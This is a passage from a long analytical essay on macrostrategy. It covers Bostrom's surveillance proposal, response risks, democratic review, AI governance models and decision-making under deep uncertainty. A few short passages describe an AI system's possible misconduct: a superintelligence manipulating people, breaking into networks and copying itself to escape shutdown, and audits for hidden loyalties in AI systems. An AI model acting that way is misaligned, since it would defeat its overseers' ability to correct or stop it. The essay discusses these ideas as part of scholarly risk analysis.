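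Authority is a much bigger problem. Each government would run the system within its own borders. Bostrom thinks that if one refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, other countries could treat it like a failed state that shelters pirates, and an effective global institution could compel it to comply. No such institution exists. He adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would suffice. But people deciding whether to accept the tags would care a great deal whether they were answering to an elected assembly or a foreign army.

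Governments might build the surveillance system because it gradually became convenient, or because they panicked after losing several cities. Bostrom admits that without such an obvious warning they may never be willing to build it, but he also argues that waiting for one could be fatal. They would therefore have to build it during a calm period, when they had the least reason to.

Bostrom takes the risk of abuse more seriously than some of his critics suggest. He warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might permanently end political progress, and that a surveillance system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent bodies to give permission before anyone can use it. If three such bodies each had a 10% chance of falling under a would-be tyrant's control within a century, and those risks were independent, the chance of all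 three falling would be 0.1%. If one president appointed all their leaders, it could be close to 10%. The safeguard therefore depends on constitutional details that Bostrom leaves for later work. It could also be too slow, since he imagines emergencies that leave only hours or days to respond.

The policing would make mistakes even if the people doing it were honest. Bostrom mentions the possibility of jailing anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city, and thinks that after a few such attacks the public might accept a hundred innocent prisoners for every real plotter. If there are 8,000 plotters, or one person in a million, jailing everyone flagged by a test that identified all of them and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000 would also imprison about 800,000 innocent people. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical essay, doubts that many people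 want to cause a global catastrophe. With only 800 plotters, using the same test would put a thousand innocent people in jail for each guilty one. Somebody would need the power to hear innocent prisoners' appeals and release them.

Bostrom also recommends smaller measures, which do much better on all four questions. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous pathogens, suppliers could check who their customers are, and funders could consider how terrorists might use a result. These organisations already exist and are able to do this. In the United States, for example, federal agencies vet people who work with certain pathogens. The measures are incomplete because, as Bostrom points out, a determined attacker could look for a country with looser rules, but a health minister could start on them immediately.

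### Choosing the order of inventions

One alternative to a ban is differential technological development, which means trying to get protective technologies before dangerous ones. Suppose a new weapon will arrive in ten years and a defence against it in fifteen, and each year with the weapon but no defence carries a 2% risk of disaster. The total risk over those five years is about 10%. Getting the defence three years sooner would cut it to about 4% without preventing the weapon.

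Cremer and Kemp doubt that this would be easier than a ban, and ask how anyone could identify risky technologies years or decades before they exist. A commenter on the announcement of their paper called the way they stated the doubt about bans "egregious", but didn't supply the missing argument.

Part of the answer is that speeding something up rarely needs anyone's permission. A foundation can pay for better air filters or disease monitoring without a treaty. Bostrom addresses researchers, funders and regulators individually, and rejects the excuse that somebody else will build a dangerous technology anyway. He argues that if a scientist's work made no difference to when a discovery happened, it would be a waste of time. A delay of even a month could matter if each month without a defence is dangerous.

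Slowing down other people's research, by contrast, requires the same power over competitors as a ban, and may be harder to police. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and then argued for years about whether particular Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. A complete ban would have avoided that argument, although inspectors would still have had to detect small tests.

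Cremer and Kemp are right about slowing technological development, but even a simple ban needs institutions to carry it out. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Bostrom lists strengthening this convention as an example of differential technological development, so he and his critics agree more than their terminology suggests.

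Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord's *The Precipice* names AI as the largest risk and then recommends research into making advanced AI safe, instead of delays, moratoria or democratic control. A company that wants to build advanced AI can easily accept this advice, since it and its competitors can each describe their own system as the safe one that should come first. The principle of developing protective technologies first was meant to slow the race to build advanced AI, but it could speed it up unless somebody without a stake in the result has the authority to decide which technologies count as protective.

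### Safety first, reflection later

Ord proposes that humanity should first reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It could then begin a "long reflection", a patient, collective discussion of what to do with its future. This order is appealing because hurried mistakes could be permanent, and people who disagree about the ideal society may still agree that they want time to think.

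Cremer and Kemp object that Ord has the order backwards in putting existential security before the long reflection, because what threatens humanity's potential depends on what that potential is. They say that, except in cases such as extinction, making the world safe involves choices between values that Ord wants to leave for later. By their account, he counts a world that has completely renounced further technological progress as a possible dystopia, even if its people wanted it. Some participants in the long reflection might prefer that world, but the people in charge of existential security would already have prevented it.

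Ord also warns that giving up further technology would guarantee that natural risks eventually destroy humanity. But at his upper estimate of natural risk, 0.05% per century, humanity could expect to survive for roughly 200,000 years, which leaves time to discuss the decision first. Cremer and Kemp also point out that people might develop defences against asteroids without developing every other technology.

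The practical difficulties are at least as serious. Somebody would have to decide when the world was safe enough to begin the discussion, and when it had gone on long enough. Meanwhile, a country that ignored the discussion and built up its wealth and weapons might be able to impose its own answer. Preventing this would require an authority over every country, and its founders would have to settle many questions about power and freedom before the discussion could start.

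Governments have managed something similar on a small scale. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 put seven countries' territorial claims on hold without deciding who was right, and gave its members the right to inspect each other's bases. It has lasted for more than sixty years. But Antarctica had no permanent inhabitants and little that anyone could profitably extract, so countries lost little by waiting. People who want to postpone decisions about AI or space would need to explain why countries would wait if they stood to lose much more.

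### Harm from the response

A response risk is the harm that a measure against a danger may cause. Macrostrategists can't dismiss it as a minor side effect, because one possible harm, a permanent worldwide tyranny, would count as an existential catastrophe under both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions.

Suppose that worldwide surveillance raises the chance of permanent tyranny by three percentage points. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, surveillance also lowers the chance of devastation by 60 points, and if the hypothesis is false, it does no good. If the two disasters are equally bad, the system is worth building only if the hypothesis is more than 5% likely to be true. The threshold would be higher if permanent tyranny is worse than the loss of 15% of the world's population, which some people would survive and recover from. Bostrom suggests that a careful project begun in calm times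 might reduce the danger of tyranny by making a panicked project unnecessary, but he does not estimate how likely that is.

Response risks are greater when people treat a danger as an emergency. Political scientists use "securitisation" to mean moving an issue from ordinary politics into national security, where leaders can claim exceptional powers and officials can keep secrets. Cremer and Kemp fear that human extinction would be the perfect excuse for such powers and secrecy, since no other threat could seem to justify so much. They cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the September 2001 attacks and which greatly expanded surveillance. They also describe how the threat of nuclear war led Americans to accept much more secrecy and to let the president alone order a nuclear attack.

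The nuclear example is especially relevant because governments were responding to a real danger of enormous destruction. It supports the critics' fear that such a danger can make a state less democratic. Their example of natural disasters is weaker. One study found that more people died where executives had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster, but the powers may not have caused the deaths. Badly run countries may both give their leaders more powers and be worse at rescuing people.

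Emergency powers don't always last. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers expired in 2022. Parts of the Patriot Act had expiry dates too, but Congress kept renewing them for years. An expiry date is therefore useful only if the legislature is willing to let the powers lapse.

Cremer and Kemp also criticise Bostrom's earlier argument that a country choosing to develop an uncontrolled technology capable of destroying all life would be committing an act of aggression, and that others could violate its sovereignty to stop it. Many people would agree if the facts were certain, but in 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Pre-emptive attack requires someone trustworthy to check the evidence, and the country that wants to attack is poorly suited to that role.

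### The population bomb

The coercion that followed Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* is a well-known case of a harmful response. Ehrlich, a biologist, wrote in 1968 that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The famines of that decade were terrible but far smaller than he predicted. New varieties of wheat and rice helped food production grow faster than the population.

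India's government had supported family planning since 1952, so Ehrlich did not start its population policy, but he was one of many prominent people who made population growth look like an emergency. In 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency for political reasons, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Officials then had sterilisation targets and little reason to fear criticism. In about a year, doctors sterilised roughly eight million people, many under pressure or by force. Gandhi called an election in 1977 and lost, partly because of anger about the sterilisations.

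Ehrlich's work resembles macrostrategy in its vivid picture of a disaster, its claim that ordinary measures would not be enough, and its neglect of how people might adapt. But Ehrlich gave dates and was far more confident than Bostrom is about black balls. He also said who should act and openly supported coercion. When an Indian minister proposed sterilising every man with three or more children, Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and should have offered helicopters and doctors. Bostrom, by contrast, declines to say whether surveillance would be desirable overall.

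Ehrlich's advice clearly specified who would act and with what authority. Its fatal weakness was the lack of protection against abuse. Critics who ask macrostrategists to be more practical should remember that a detailed plan for a bad policy is more dangerous than a vague one. More empirical training would not necessarily have helped either, since Ehrlich was an accomplished scientist with plenty of data.

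### Working with the institutions that exist

Srinivasan makes a broader complaint about effective altruism in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of a book by William MacAskill. Most of the review concerns global poverty. She argues that the movement neglects the deeper causes of misery, such as debt, war and exploitation, and tries to understand power only to work with it. She adds that when some of its members turn to existential risk, they conclude that the world should spend more on AI research, which is a welcome message in Silicon Valley.

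One of Srinivasan's examples is a student who was considering entering politics. MacAskill valued the student's attempt at £8 million, based on the historical odds of such a student becoming a member of Parliament, about one in thirty, and an estimate of the resources that a member controls. Srinivasan asks how anyone would do this for a revolutionary. If the calculation works at all for the student, it is because Parliament exists and hundreds of people have sat in it. There are no records from which to estimate the value of working towards a very different society.

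The value of a world government would be just as hard to estimate. Creating one would drastically change existing institutions, though, so Srinivasan's complaint about leaving them alone doesn't apply to "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom is willing to imagine enormous political change, but he doesn't give the account of power that she asks for, including who would gain from the change and who would resist it.

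The philosopher Brian Berkey defends effective altruism against this kind of criticism in *The institutional critique of effective altruism* (2018). He argues that no version of the critique is both plausible and inconsistent with the movement's core commitments. If changing institutions would do the most good, effective altruists should support it. A Knowledge at Wharton interview with him includes a comparison to a battlefield doctor, who should still treat a wounded soldier instead of only protesting against the war.

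This is a good defence of buying mosquito nets, since people die of malaria while trade policy is being debated. It helps macrostrategists less, because a researcher who recommends global governance is more like someone proposing a way to end the war, who has to consider whether the armies would accept it. Srinivasan also accepts that effective altruists could in principle support radical change, and her complaint is mainly about what they had done so far.

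### Asking citizens

Cremer and Kemp propose letting far more people judge the field's recommendations. Researchers could survey the public, and assemblies of ordinary citizens could discuss proposals before governments adopt them. Cremer and Kemp argue that the people who would bear a risk should decide whether to take it, and that voters would restrain extreme ideas. They doubt, for instance, that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of settling the galaxy. They add that democracies tend to prevent famines and make war less likely.

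The Indian election of 1977 supports the idea that voters can stop an abusive policy, although they did so only after it had done harm. Cremer and Kemp also cite surveys in which the public showed little support for using nuclear weapons. But in a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, most Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Cremer and Kemp could reply that people think more carefully when they deliberate together than when they answer a survey, which is one reason the two favour assemblies.

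Citizens' assemblies should face the same four questions as surveillance. Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion more widely, the government held a referendum in 2018, and about two-thirds of voters agreed. The assembly mattered because Irish law gave voters the final decision. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery discussed climate change and presented its conclusions at the UN climate conference, but no government had to follow them. Existential risks are mostly global, so an assembly about them would be more like the Global Assembly than Ireland's.

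A commenter on Cremer and Kemp's announcement complained that they never mention how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. People who aren't born yet can't vote, and living voters may prefer benefits now. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can question public bodies' decisions but can't overrule them. Democratic review therefore protects better against reckless measures than against neglect of future generations. It is still valuable for proposals like the freedom tag, where the main worry is the measure itself.

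### Direction before design

Defenders reply that early research has to find the right direction before anyone designs institutions, since it would be premature to write rules for a world inspectorate without knowing what it should inspect. This is reasonable, but designing an institution can also show whether the direction is possible. In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The plan was detailed enough for the Soviet Union to object to particular parts, especially inspections and the loss of its veto over punishments. The negotiations failed, but the negotiators learned which disagreements stood in the way, something they would not have learned from a general call for international control.

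Bostrom's other defence is that he discussed surveillance only conditionally. He told Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what a general ability to survive a black ball would require, and he acknowledged "massive risks". Cherwell's article, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, nevertheless reported that he had argued for mass surveillance. The magazine Nautilus described him as arguing that universal surveillance was the only defence against a global catastrophe. Even the critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* sometimes called such surveillance Bostrom's plan, wording that was conceded to be sloppy after a reader objected.

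These readers were unfair to Bostrom, but they confirm the worry that people will miss his conditions. A writer who discusses an authoritarian measure conditionally could reduce the danger by also stating, in the same place, when nobody should adopt it.

A further reply is that macrostrategists do talk to real institutions, though governments still need a reason to follow their advice. Ord has advised the World Health Organization, and the UN Secretary-General's 2021 report *Our Common Agenda* discusses existential risk. The report also named a body that could act on behalf of future generations, proposing that the UN's idle Trusteeship Council take on that role. But changing the council's role in the UN Charter would need the approval of two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. In 2024 the member states adopted a Declaration on Future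 Generations, which isn't legally binding.

### Later proposals

Some recent work deals with institutions much more directly. In "Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI" (2025), Bostrom considers letting companies develop artificial general intelligence while people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host country would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. He calls the model very imperfect but thinks it may be more practical than a secret national project or a new international laboratory, especially if time is short.

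Forethought's researchers have studied Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, as a model for a joint AI project. Intelsat members' votes depended on how much they invested, which gave the United States a majority at first. In a 2025 Forethought report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that auditors check them for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control the most capable ones.

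| Proposal | Who acts, and with what authority | Why they might | Main weakness if someone abuses power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Companies and a host government, mostly under existing law | Profit, and less hostility from other countries | The host government could seize the company |
| A joint project like Intelsat | Several governments, under a new treaty | A share of the technology and its benefits | The leading country could leave or take over |
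| Safeguards against AI-assisted coups | AI developers and governments, over systems they control | Each fears that somebody else will seize power | Leaders might remove limits on themselves |

All three are easier to assess than advice to humanity. For example, a lawyer can examine whether foreign shareholders would have any protection, and might notice that owning shares does not guarantee control. If a company's founders hold 10% of the shares, with ten votes for each, and everyone else has one vote per share, the founders have about 53% of the votes. Investors from a hundred countries could own the other 90% and still lose every vote. Poor countries could also afford fewer shares, so they would have less influence and receive less of the profit.

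Protecting against abuse is still the hardest part. Courts and contracts work because governments usually obey them, and a government that controlled vastly superior AI might no longer need to. The coup report is the most useful because its subject is abuse, and developers could adopt several of its measures now without waiting for a treaty. They have the strongest reason to do so before any of them knows who will end up in control, because the leaders of a group that was clearly ahead would have to give up power they already had.

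## The defence from decisions under deep uncertainty

Macrostrategists' broadest reply to their critics concedes that their evidence is poor. They argue that governments and companies often have to act without good evidence, and will decide better if somebody has thought about the distant consequences first. For example, AI developers who adopted safeguards against coups today would be acting before anyone knew whether an AI system could help a small group seize a country. Unlike the argument from stakes, this reply doesn't depend on the future being astronomically large, so people who care only about the next century can use it too.

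### Degrees of not knowing

A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land but does know the chance of each number. Decision theorists call this risk. In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa contrasted it with uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but have no probabilities for them. Under deep uncertainty, the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes.

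*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes a finer scale of uncertainty that W. E. Walker and colleagues proposed. At the shallow end, statistics capture the uncertainty well. Further down, people can describe a range of outcomes but can't say how likely each one is, because they don't understand well enough what produces them. Deeper still, they know they lack even a good scientific basis for writing scenarios. At the bottom, they don't know what they don't know. One problem can involve several levels. Engineers designing a sea wall know how concrete behaves and have a range of estimates for sea-level rise, but they have little idea who will live behind the wall in 2300. Bostrom's black ball is near the bottom of the scale, since nobody can say what the technology would be.

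The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate change, advises people to make their best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value anyway. Mogensen and Thorstad explain that many analysts resist this because a policy that is best under one guess may be disastrous under another that fits the evidence equally well.

### The defence and its premises

The defence has three premises and a conclusion:

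1. People are already making choices that will affect the distant future.
2. Better evidence will not arrive before they have to choose.
3. Structured speculation improves those choices more than leaving the assumptions unstated does.
4. Therefore, structured speculation is worth funding.

Hardly anyone denies that people are making such choices. Finland, for example, has dug a repository meant to keep spent nuclear fuel isolated for about 100,000 years, and its planners could at least study the rock for evidence of how well it would do so. But a choice can also have enormous long-term effects that no adviser could have foreseen. Nobody in 1450 could have told Gutenberg that his press would help to spread the Reformation.

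People disagree more about whether better evidence will arrive in time, especially for AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the view that humanity will pass several "checkpoints" at which it can still stop a dangerous superintelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker simply advises against building an all-powerful doomsday computer. Other sceptics point out that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy, and that people could switch it off.

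Swoboda and colleagues expect little from checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists, because it could manipulate people, break into networks and copy itself before anyone shut it down. This reply assumes a system far better than people at nearly everything, and a critic may doubt that anyone will suddenly build one that capable. Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before a superintelligence exists more promising, but it works only if developers can recognise a dangerous system in advance and competitors agree not to build it. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause proposed in an open letter in 2023.

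In August and September 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after incidents involving its own agents. A pause by one company after something has gone wrong is much less than an agreement among rivals, but it is evidence that some later chances to correct course are real. Researchers also learned things from the incidents about misbehaving agents that they could only have guessed at in 2014.

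80,000 Hours considers the related objection that speculative questions should wait until there is more information, and perhaps AI tools to help answer them. It replies that nobody knows which risks will become urgent or when it will be best to act on each, and that AI progresses too unevenly for anyone to count on automating this research soon. That is a good reason not to postpone all of the research. But if nobody knows when a chance to act will end, it may also last long enough for better evidence to arrive. Whether a decision can wait for that evidence probably varies, so a defender has to argue case by case that it cannot.

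Even if there are later checkpoints, somebody has to work out beforehand which warning signs would justify stopping, because a company that has spent billions on a system will find it hard to judge that fairly at the checkpoint.

The remaining claim is that structured speculation is better than silent assumptions. Writing an assumption down allows others to challenge it, as Soares challenged Carlsmith's. But besides silent assumptions, officials without a macrostrategist have laws, experience and a habit of moving in small steps, which they and their predecessors developed partly by making mistakes. A clear written argument can persuade them to abandon all of that, and the argument may be wrong. So whether structured speculation is better depends on how often it is right.

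### When speculative research pays

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if one learns something before making it. Suppose a government is considering a project that will do 10 units of good with probability 0.6 and 10 units of harm otherwise. Going ahead has an expected value of 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and doing nothing is worth 0.

Now suppose researchers can find out whether the project is good or harmful, and are right 70% of the time. If the government goes ahead only when they approve, there is a 42% chance that it carries out a good project (0.6 × 0.7) and a 12% chance that it carries out a harmful one (0.4 × 0.3). The expected value rises to 3. Other levels of reliability give these results:

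| How often the researchers are right | Expected value of following them | Change from simply going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 |
| 60% | 2 | 0 |
| 70% | 3 | +1 |
| 80% | 4 | +2 |
| 100% | 6 | +4 |

Researchers who are right 60% of the time do not improve the government's decision, although they do better than chance. The government already thought the project 60% likely to be good. If the researchers report that it is harmful, that probability falls to exactly 50%, which is no reason to cancel. If the researchers were right less than 60% of the time, a government that always followed their advice would do worse than one that had never hired them.

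Raising the stakes does not change this threshold. If the project could do 10 trillion units of good or harm, research that is right 70% of the time would be worth a trillion units, but research that is right 60% of the time would still be worth nothing. Three undiscovered considerations, each with a 20% chance of reversing the verdict, would lower researchers' accuracy to about 61%. At the original stakes, their research would then add less than a tenth of a unit, before subtracting the salaries the government pays.

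Defenders can get a better result by making the project in the example equally likely to be good or harmful. Going ahead would then be worth nothing on average, and researchers who were right 60% of the time would add one unit. Research helps most on questions where people are least sure what to do, and macrostrategists mostly work on such questions. But they still have to do better than chance, and waiting may be just as useful. In the original example, a delay that revealed the truth but halved the benefit of a good project would be worth 3 units, as much as relying on researchers who are right 70% of the time.

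Researchers can also help by thinking of a better project, even if they misjudge the original. A safer version certain to do 4 units of good would be worth twice as much as going ahead with the original, so a one-in-four chance of finding it adds half a unit on average. Other people can check whether the new version works, so its inventor needs imagination more than reliability. For example, biologists can assess Bostrom's proposal to leave DNA synthesis to a few companies.

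When nobody else can check a verdict, the defence depends on how reliable such verdicts are, which the critics dispute. They can argue that the reliability is close to 50%. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead, and notes that some demographers advise against population forecasts beyond about 30 years. A verdict about whether something is good or bad may need less detail than a forecast. A doctor can tell a patient to stop smoking without predicting the year of a heart attack, although the doctor has records of millions of smokers to draw on.

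DiGiovanni's post *Cluelessness* (2026) suggests testing forecasting methods both in fields where people have often discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions and in fields where they rarely have. A method that kept working as reversals became more frequent would deserve more trust on questions about the distant future. The results would be better evidence than either side has now, though they would not measure the method's reliability on those questions.

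### Planning for many futures at once

Some analysts accept deep uncertainty and try to plan without deciding which future is likely. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for this called robust decision making, which uses a computer to test each policy in a very large number of imagined futures.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe how Robalino and Lempert used it in 2000 to ask whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-efficient technology. Robalino and Lempert built a model of an economy in which varied people decide how much energy to use and those decisions affect later ones. They compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. Some quantities in the model were well known, but many had only a plausible range, so they used a search program to choose 1,611 combinations of values that represented the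 possibilities reasonably well. They then identified the five quantities that mattered most to the decision and varied those.

For each future, they calculated every policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. The combination could do better than a tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technologies became more efficient with scale or people learned about them by adopting them. The last step is to search a wider range of possible futures for ones in which the recommended policy fails, and to improve the policy if necessary.

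Nobody had to believe in any one of the 1,611 futures. Robalino and Lempert also mapped which policy would be best under different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that does not fit textbook assumptions. A minister who disagreed with them about those probabilities could still use the map to choose a policy.

Thorstad uses flood walls as an example in a short piece for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*. Suppose a city must choose a wall, and the total cost of building it and repairing flood damage, in millions of pounds, would be as follows:

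| Wall | Small rise in sea level | Moderate rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 60 | 200 |
| Medium | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| High | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A planner who is 90% sure of a small rise, and gives the other two outcomes 5% each, will minimise the expected cost by choosing the low wall. If she is only 60% sure and gives the others 20% each, she should choose the medium wall. The medium wall costs at most £20 million more than the best choice, while the low wall could cost £120 million more and the high wall £70 million more. Someone looking at the table might also propose a medium wall with foundations strong enough for a high one. Thorstad counts finding new options like this among the method's uses.

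Choosing the medium wall for this reason is an example of robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend it when maximising expected value may be self-deceptive. The planner asks what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

Mogensen and Thorstad worry that counting futures in this way may bring probabilities back in indirectly, because it treats all the futures as equally likely. If the city accepts only a regret of £5 million or less, each wall is good enough in exactly one of the three futures. Splitting the large rise into three slightly different versions would then make the high wall look the most robust, although nobody has learned anything about the sea. They think the problem may have an answer, but the problem is serious for macrostrategists, who can invent as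 many futures as they like.

They also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough" instead of looking for the option that is best in the most futures. As a possible answer, they compare the rule to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. A policy would get one vote for each set of probabilities that fits the evidence and under which the policy does acceptably well, and the policy with the most votes would win. A policy that is acceptable under nearly every set can then beat one that ranks first under a few sets and is terrible under the rest.

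In *General-purpose institutional decision-making heuristics*, Thorstad argues that methods such as robust decision making are best understood as heuristics, practical rules that an institution can apply to many kinds of problem. On this view, they need to work well for organisations with limited time and knowledge, even if a perfectly rational agent might do something else. Evidence that they work is limited. *Tough enough?* points out that the tools are too new for anyone to have seen the long-run results of using them. *Decision making under deep uncertainties* (2021), a review of 37 cases, found such methods effective for developing plans under many deep uncertainties, but all 37 concerned infrastructure, where planners usually know a good deal about what they are building.

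Nobody could build a comparable model of a black ball, because nobody knows what the model should include, but the tools can still help assess responses to one. Worldwide surveillance might do well in futures where a black ball appears and the government is decent, but it would be disastrous where a tyrant took over. Checking who orders dangerous DNA would do little harm in either case and might prevent an attack. A planner who wanted a tolerable result in most futures would start with the checks, so this approach tends to favour modest measures over the drastic ones that have made macrostrategy notorious. It also gives macrostrategists the useful job of thinking of futures in which a popular plan fails.

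### Cluelessness

All these methods assume that people can tell roughly how good an outcome would be. Greaves has argued that this is often impossible once distant effects count. She distinguishes two kinds of ignorance and calls the first simple cluelessness. For example, helping a stranger across the road may change whom he meets and which children are eventually born, and one of them could become a tyrant. But not helping him could just as easily have that effect, so people can reasonably ignore the possibility.

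Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. Mosquito nets save children's lives and also affect population growth, incomes and politics for generations. There are specific reasons to expect some of these effects to be good and others bad, and nobody knows how to weigh those reasons against each other. Bostrom's ladder of arguments about nanotechnology contains many reasons of this kind.

Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, ask how people can avoid being paralysed by long-term effects, or having to investigate them before every decision. They answer that heuristics can let people ignore these effects in ordinary decisions. This is less useful to macrostrategists, who study the effects that the heuristics leave out.

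DiGiovanni goes further with an argument from our unawareness of many possible consequences, which have never occurred to us or have occurred to us only in vague outline. The argument concerns impartial altruists, who count everyone's interests equally wherever and whenever they live. DiGiovanni argues that they are justified in preferring one action to another only if they have reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would rate the first higher. DiGiovanni holds that we understand any two actions' effects across the whole cosmos too vaguely to have such a reason, and concludes that no action is justified over any other on purely impartial grounds.

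Under deep uncertainty, unlike ordinary doubt, the evidence doesn't support any single probability. Suppose that for the project with a 60% chance of success, it supports only a range from 40% to 70%. The project's expected value is then anywhere from −2 to +4. Broome would tell the government to choose a figure and act on it. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that choosing one would be arbitrary, and that an impartial altruist has no justified preference between two options if neither is better across the whole range.

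This threatens the defence as well as the research, because funding macrostrategy is an action with unknown effects. For example, a paper about a danger might help someone cause it. But critics can't use the argument against macrostrategy alone, because if it works, they also have no impartial grounds for preferring to fund mosquito nets.

DiGiovanni rejects the common reply that unknown good and bad effects cancel out, arguing that people have various reasons to expect effects in each direction and no reason to think that these balance exactly. When a reader objected that any such reasons should be used to improve the estimate, DiGiovanni replied that they point in several directions and that nobody knows what they imply overall.

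Gregory Lewis, another critic, argues that people's judgements need only be slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni responds that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences track the truth, and that success with near-term forecasts is only weak evidence that they do. This repeats the earlier dispute about reliability, over an even longer period. The judgements can be less accurate than the government needed in the worked example, since someone with no prior view gains from any accuracy above 50%. But Lewis still needs a reason to think that their accuracy is above 50%.

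*The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a 2026 competition for critiques of the argument, objects that it is unclear where people's understanding becomes too vague to support a best guess. Everyday decisions also have consequences that nobody has thought of, and people aren't clueless about all of those decisions. DiGiovanni draws the line where comparing two actions depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This test is sensible, but it doesn't establish that every pair of actions fails it. Most people are confident that starting a nuclear war would be worse than not starting one. DiGiovanni could answer that their confidence comes from ordinary objections to killing, which don't require adding up all future consequences.

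That answer also limits how far the argument weakens the defence. DiGiovanni says that honesty, compassion and other values can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences. A government that wants its citizens to be alive and free in 2100 doesn't need to know how its policies will affect other galaxies. It can still use speculative research, provided that the researchers' judgements about the next 75 years are reliable enough.

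*Axiological Cluelessness* assumes similar ignorance but reaches a different conclusion. In what it calls the strong form, people know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad, so they should treat equally good and bad futures as equally likely, which makes the expected value of the distant future zero. Preventing extinction would still save the people alive at the time, but their descendants would add nothing to its expected value. On Bostrom's cautious figures, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives, but the same reduction is worth about 80 lives if only today's eight billion people count.

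DiGiovanni would reject this exact balance too. The preprint calls the strong form only plausible, and says it is more probable that people should adjust their estimates for their ignorance without reducing them to zero. One reason to expect a good future is that most people would prefer one and will work for it, although that hasn't always been enough. But the size of the population, which dominates Bostrom's calculation, is not evidence of whether those people will be glad to be alive.

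### Bostrom's six remedies

Bostrom raised much of this problem himself in his 2014 talk on crucial considerations. He said he had no crisp answer, but suggested six things to try a little of:

1. Don't act hastily, especially in ways that nobody can undo.
2. Invest in more analysis, to find the missing considerations.
3. Change your estimates less than a striking new argument seems to require, because another may soon follow.
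4. Allow for doubt about ethics by imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability.
5. Give more weight to near-term and convenient goals.
6. Improve civilisation's ability to think wisely about these questions, instead of pursuing very specific goals.

Avoiding irrevocable steps looks like the best of these. Suppose the government in the worked example could stop its project at the first sign of harm, so that a failure would lose 2 units instead of 10. The expected value of going ahead would be 5.2, more than with researchers who are right 80% of the time. The government would need to notice the harm while it was still small, which is easier with a flood wall than with a technology that spreads by itself.

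Funding more analysis helps only if the analysis is reliable, so the proposal won't persuade anyone who already doubts that. Bostrom's advice about near-term goals is a larger concession to the critics than one might expect from him. He says that someone who is partly selfish and partly altruistic might act on the selfish part until the altruistic reasoning becomes stable. By the same logic, a donor who cares about both present poverty and the distant future could give to the poor in the meantime.

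He thought that improving civilisation's capacity for wise deliberation seemed "robustly desirable", but admitted that a later consideration might show it to be a mistake. DiGiovanni doubts that leaving the problem to wiser successors avoids it, since people today would have to know that their efforts will produce wiser successors and won't do more harm along the way.

Bostrom also looked for "signposts", goals concrete enough to guide action and clearly good or clearly bad. He was unsure whether faster economic growth was good, but confident about international peace. He also thought that faster growth of the effective altruism movement looked "robustly good". In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a jury later convicted its founder, one of the movement's largest donors, of fraud. The movement may still have done more good than harm, but its growth carried dangers that Bostrom's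 2014 list left out, even though they emerged within eight years rather than millions.

### A portfolio of efforts

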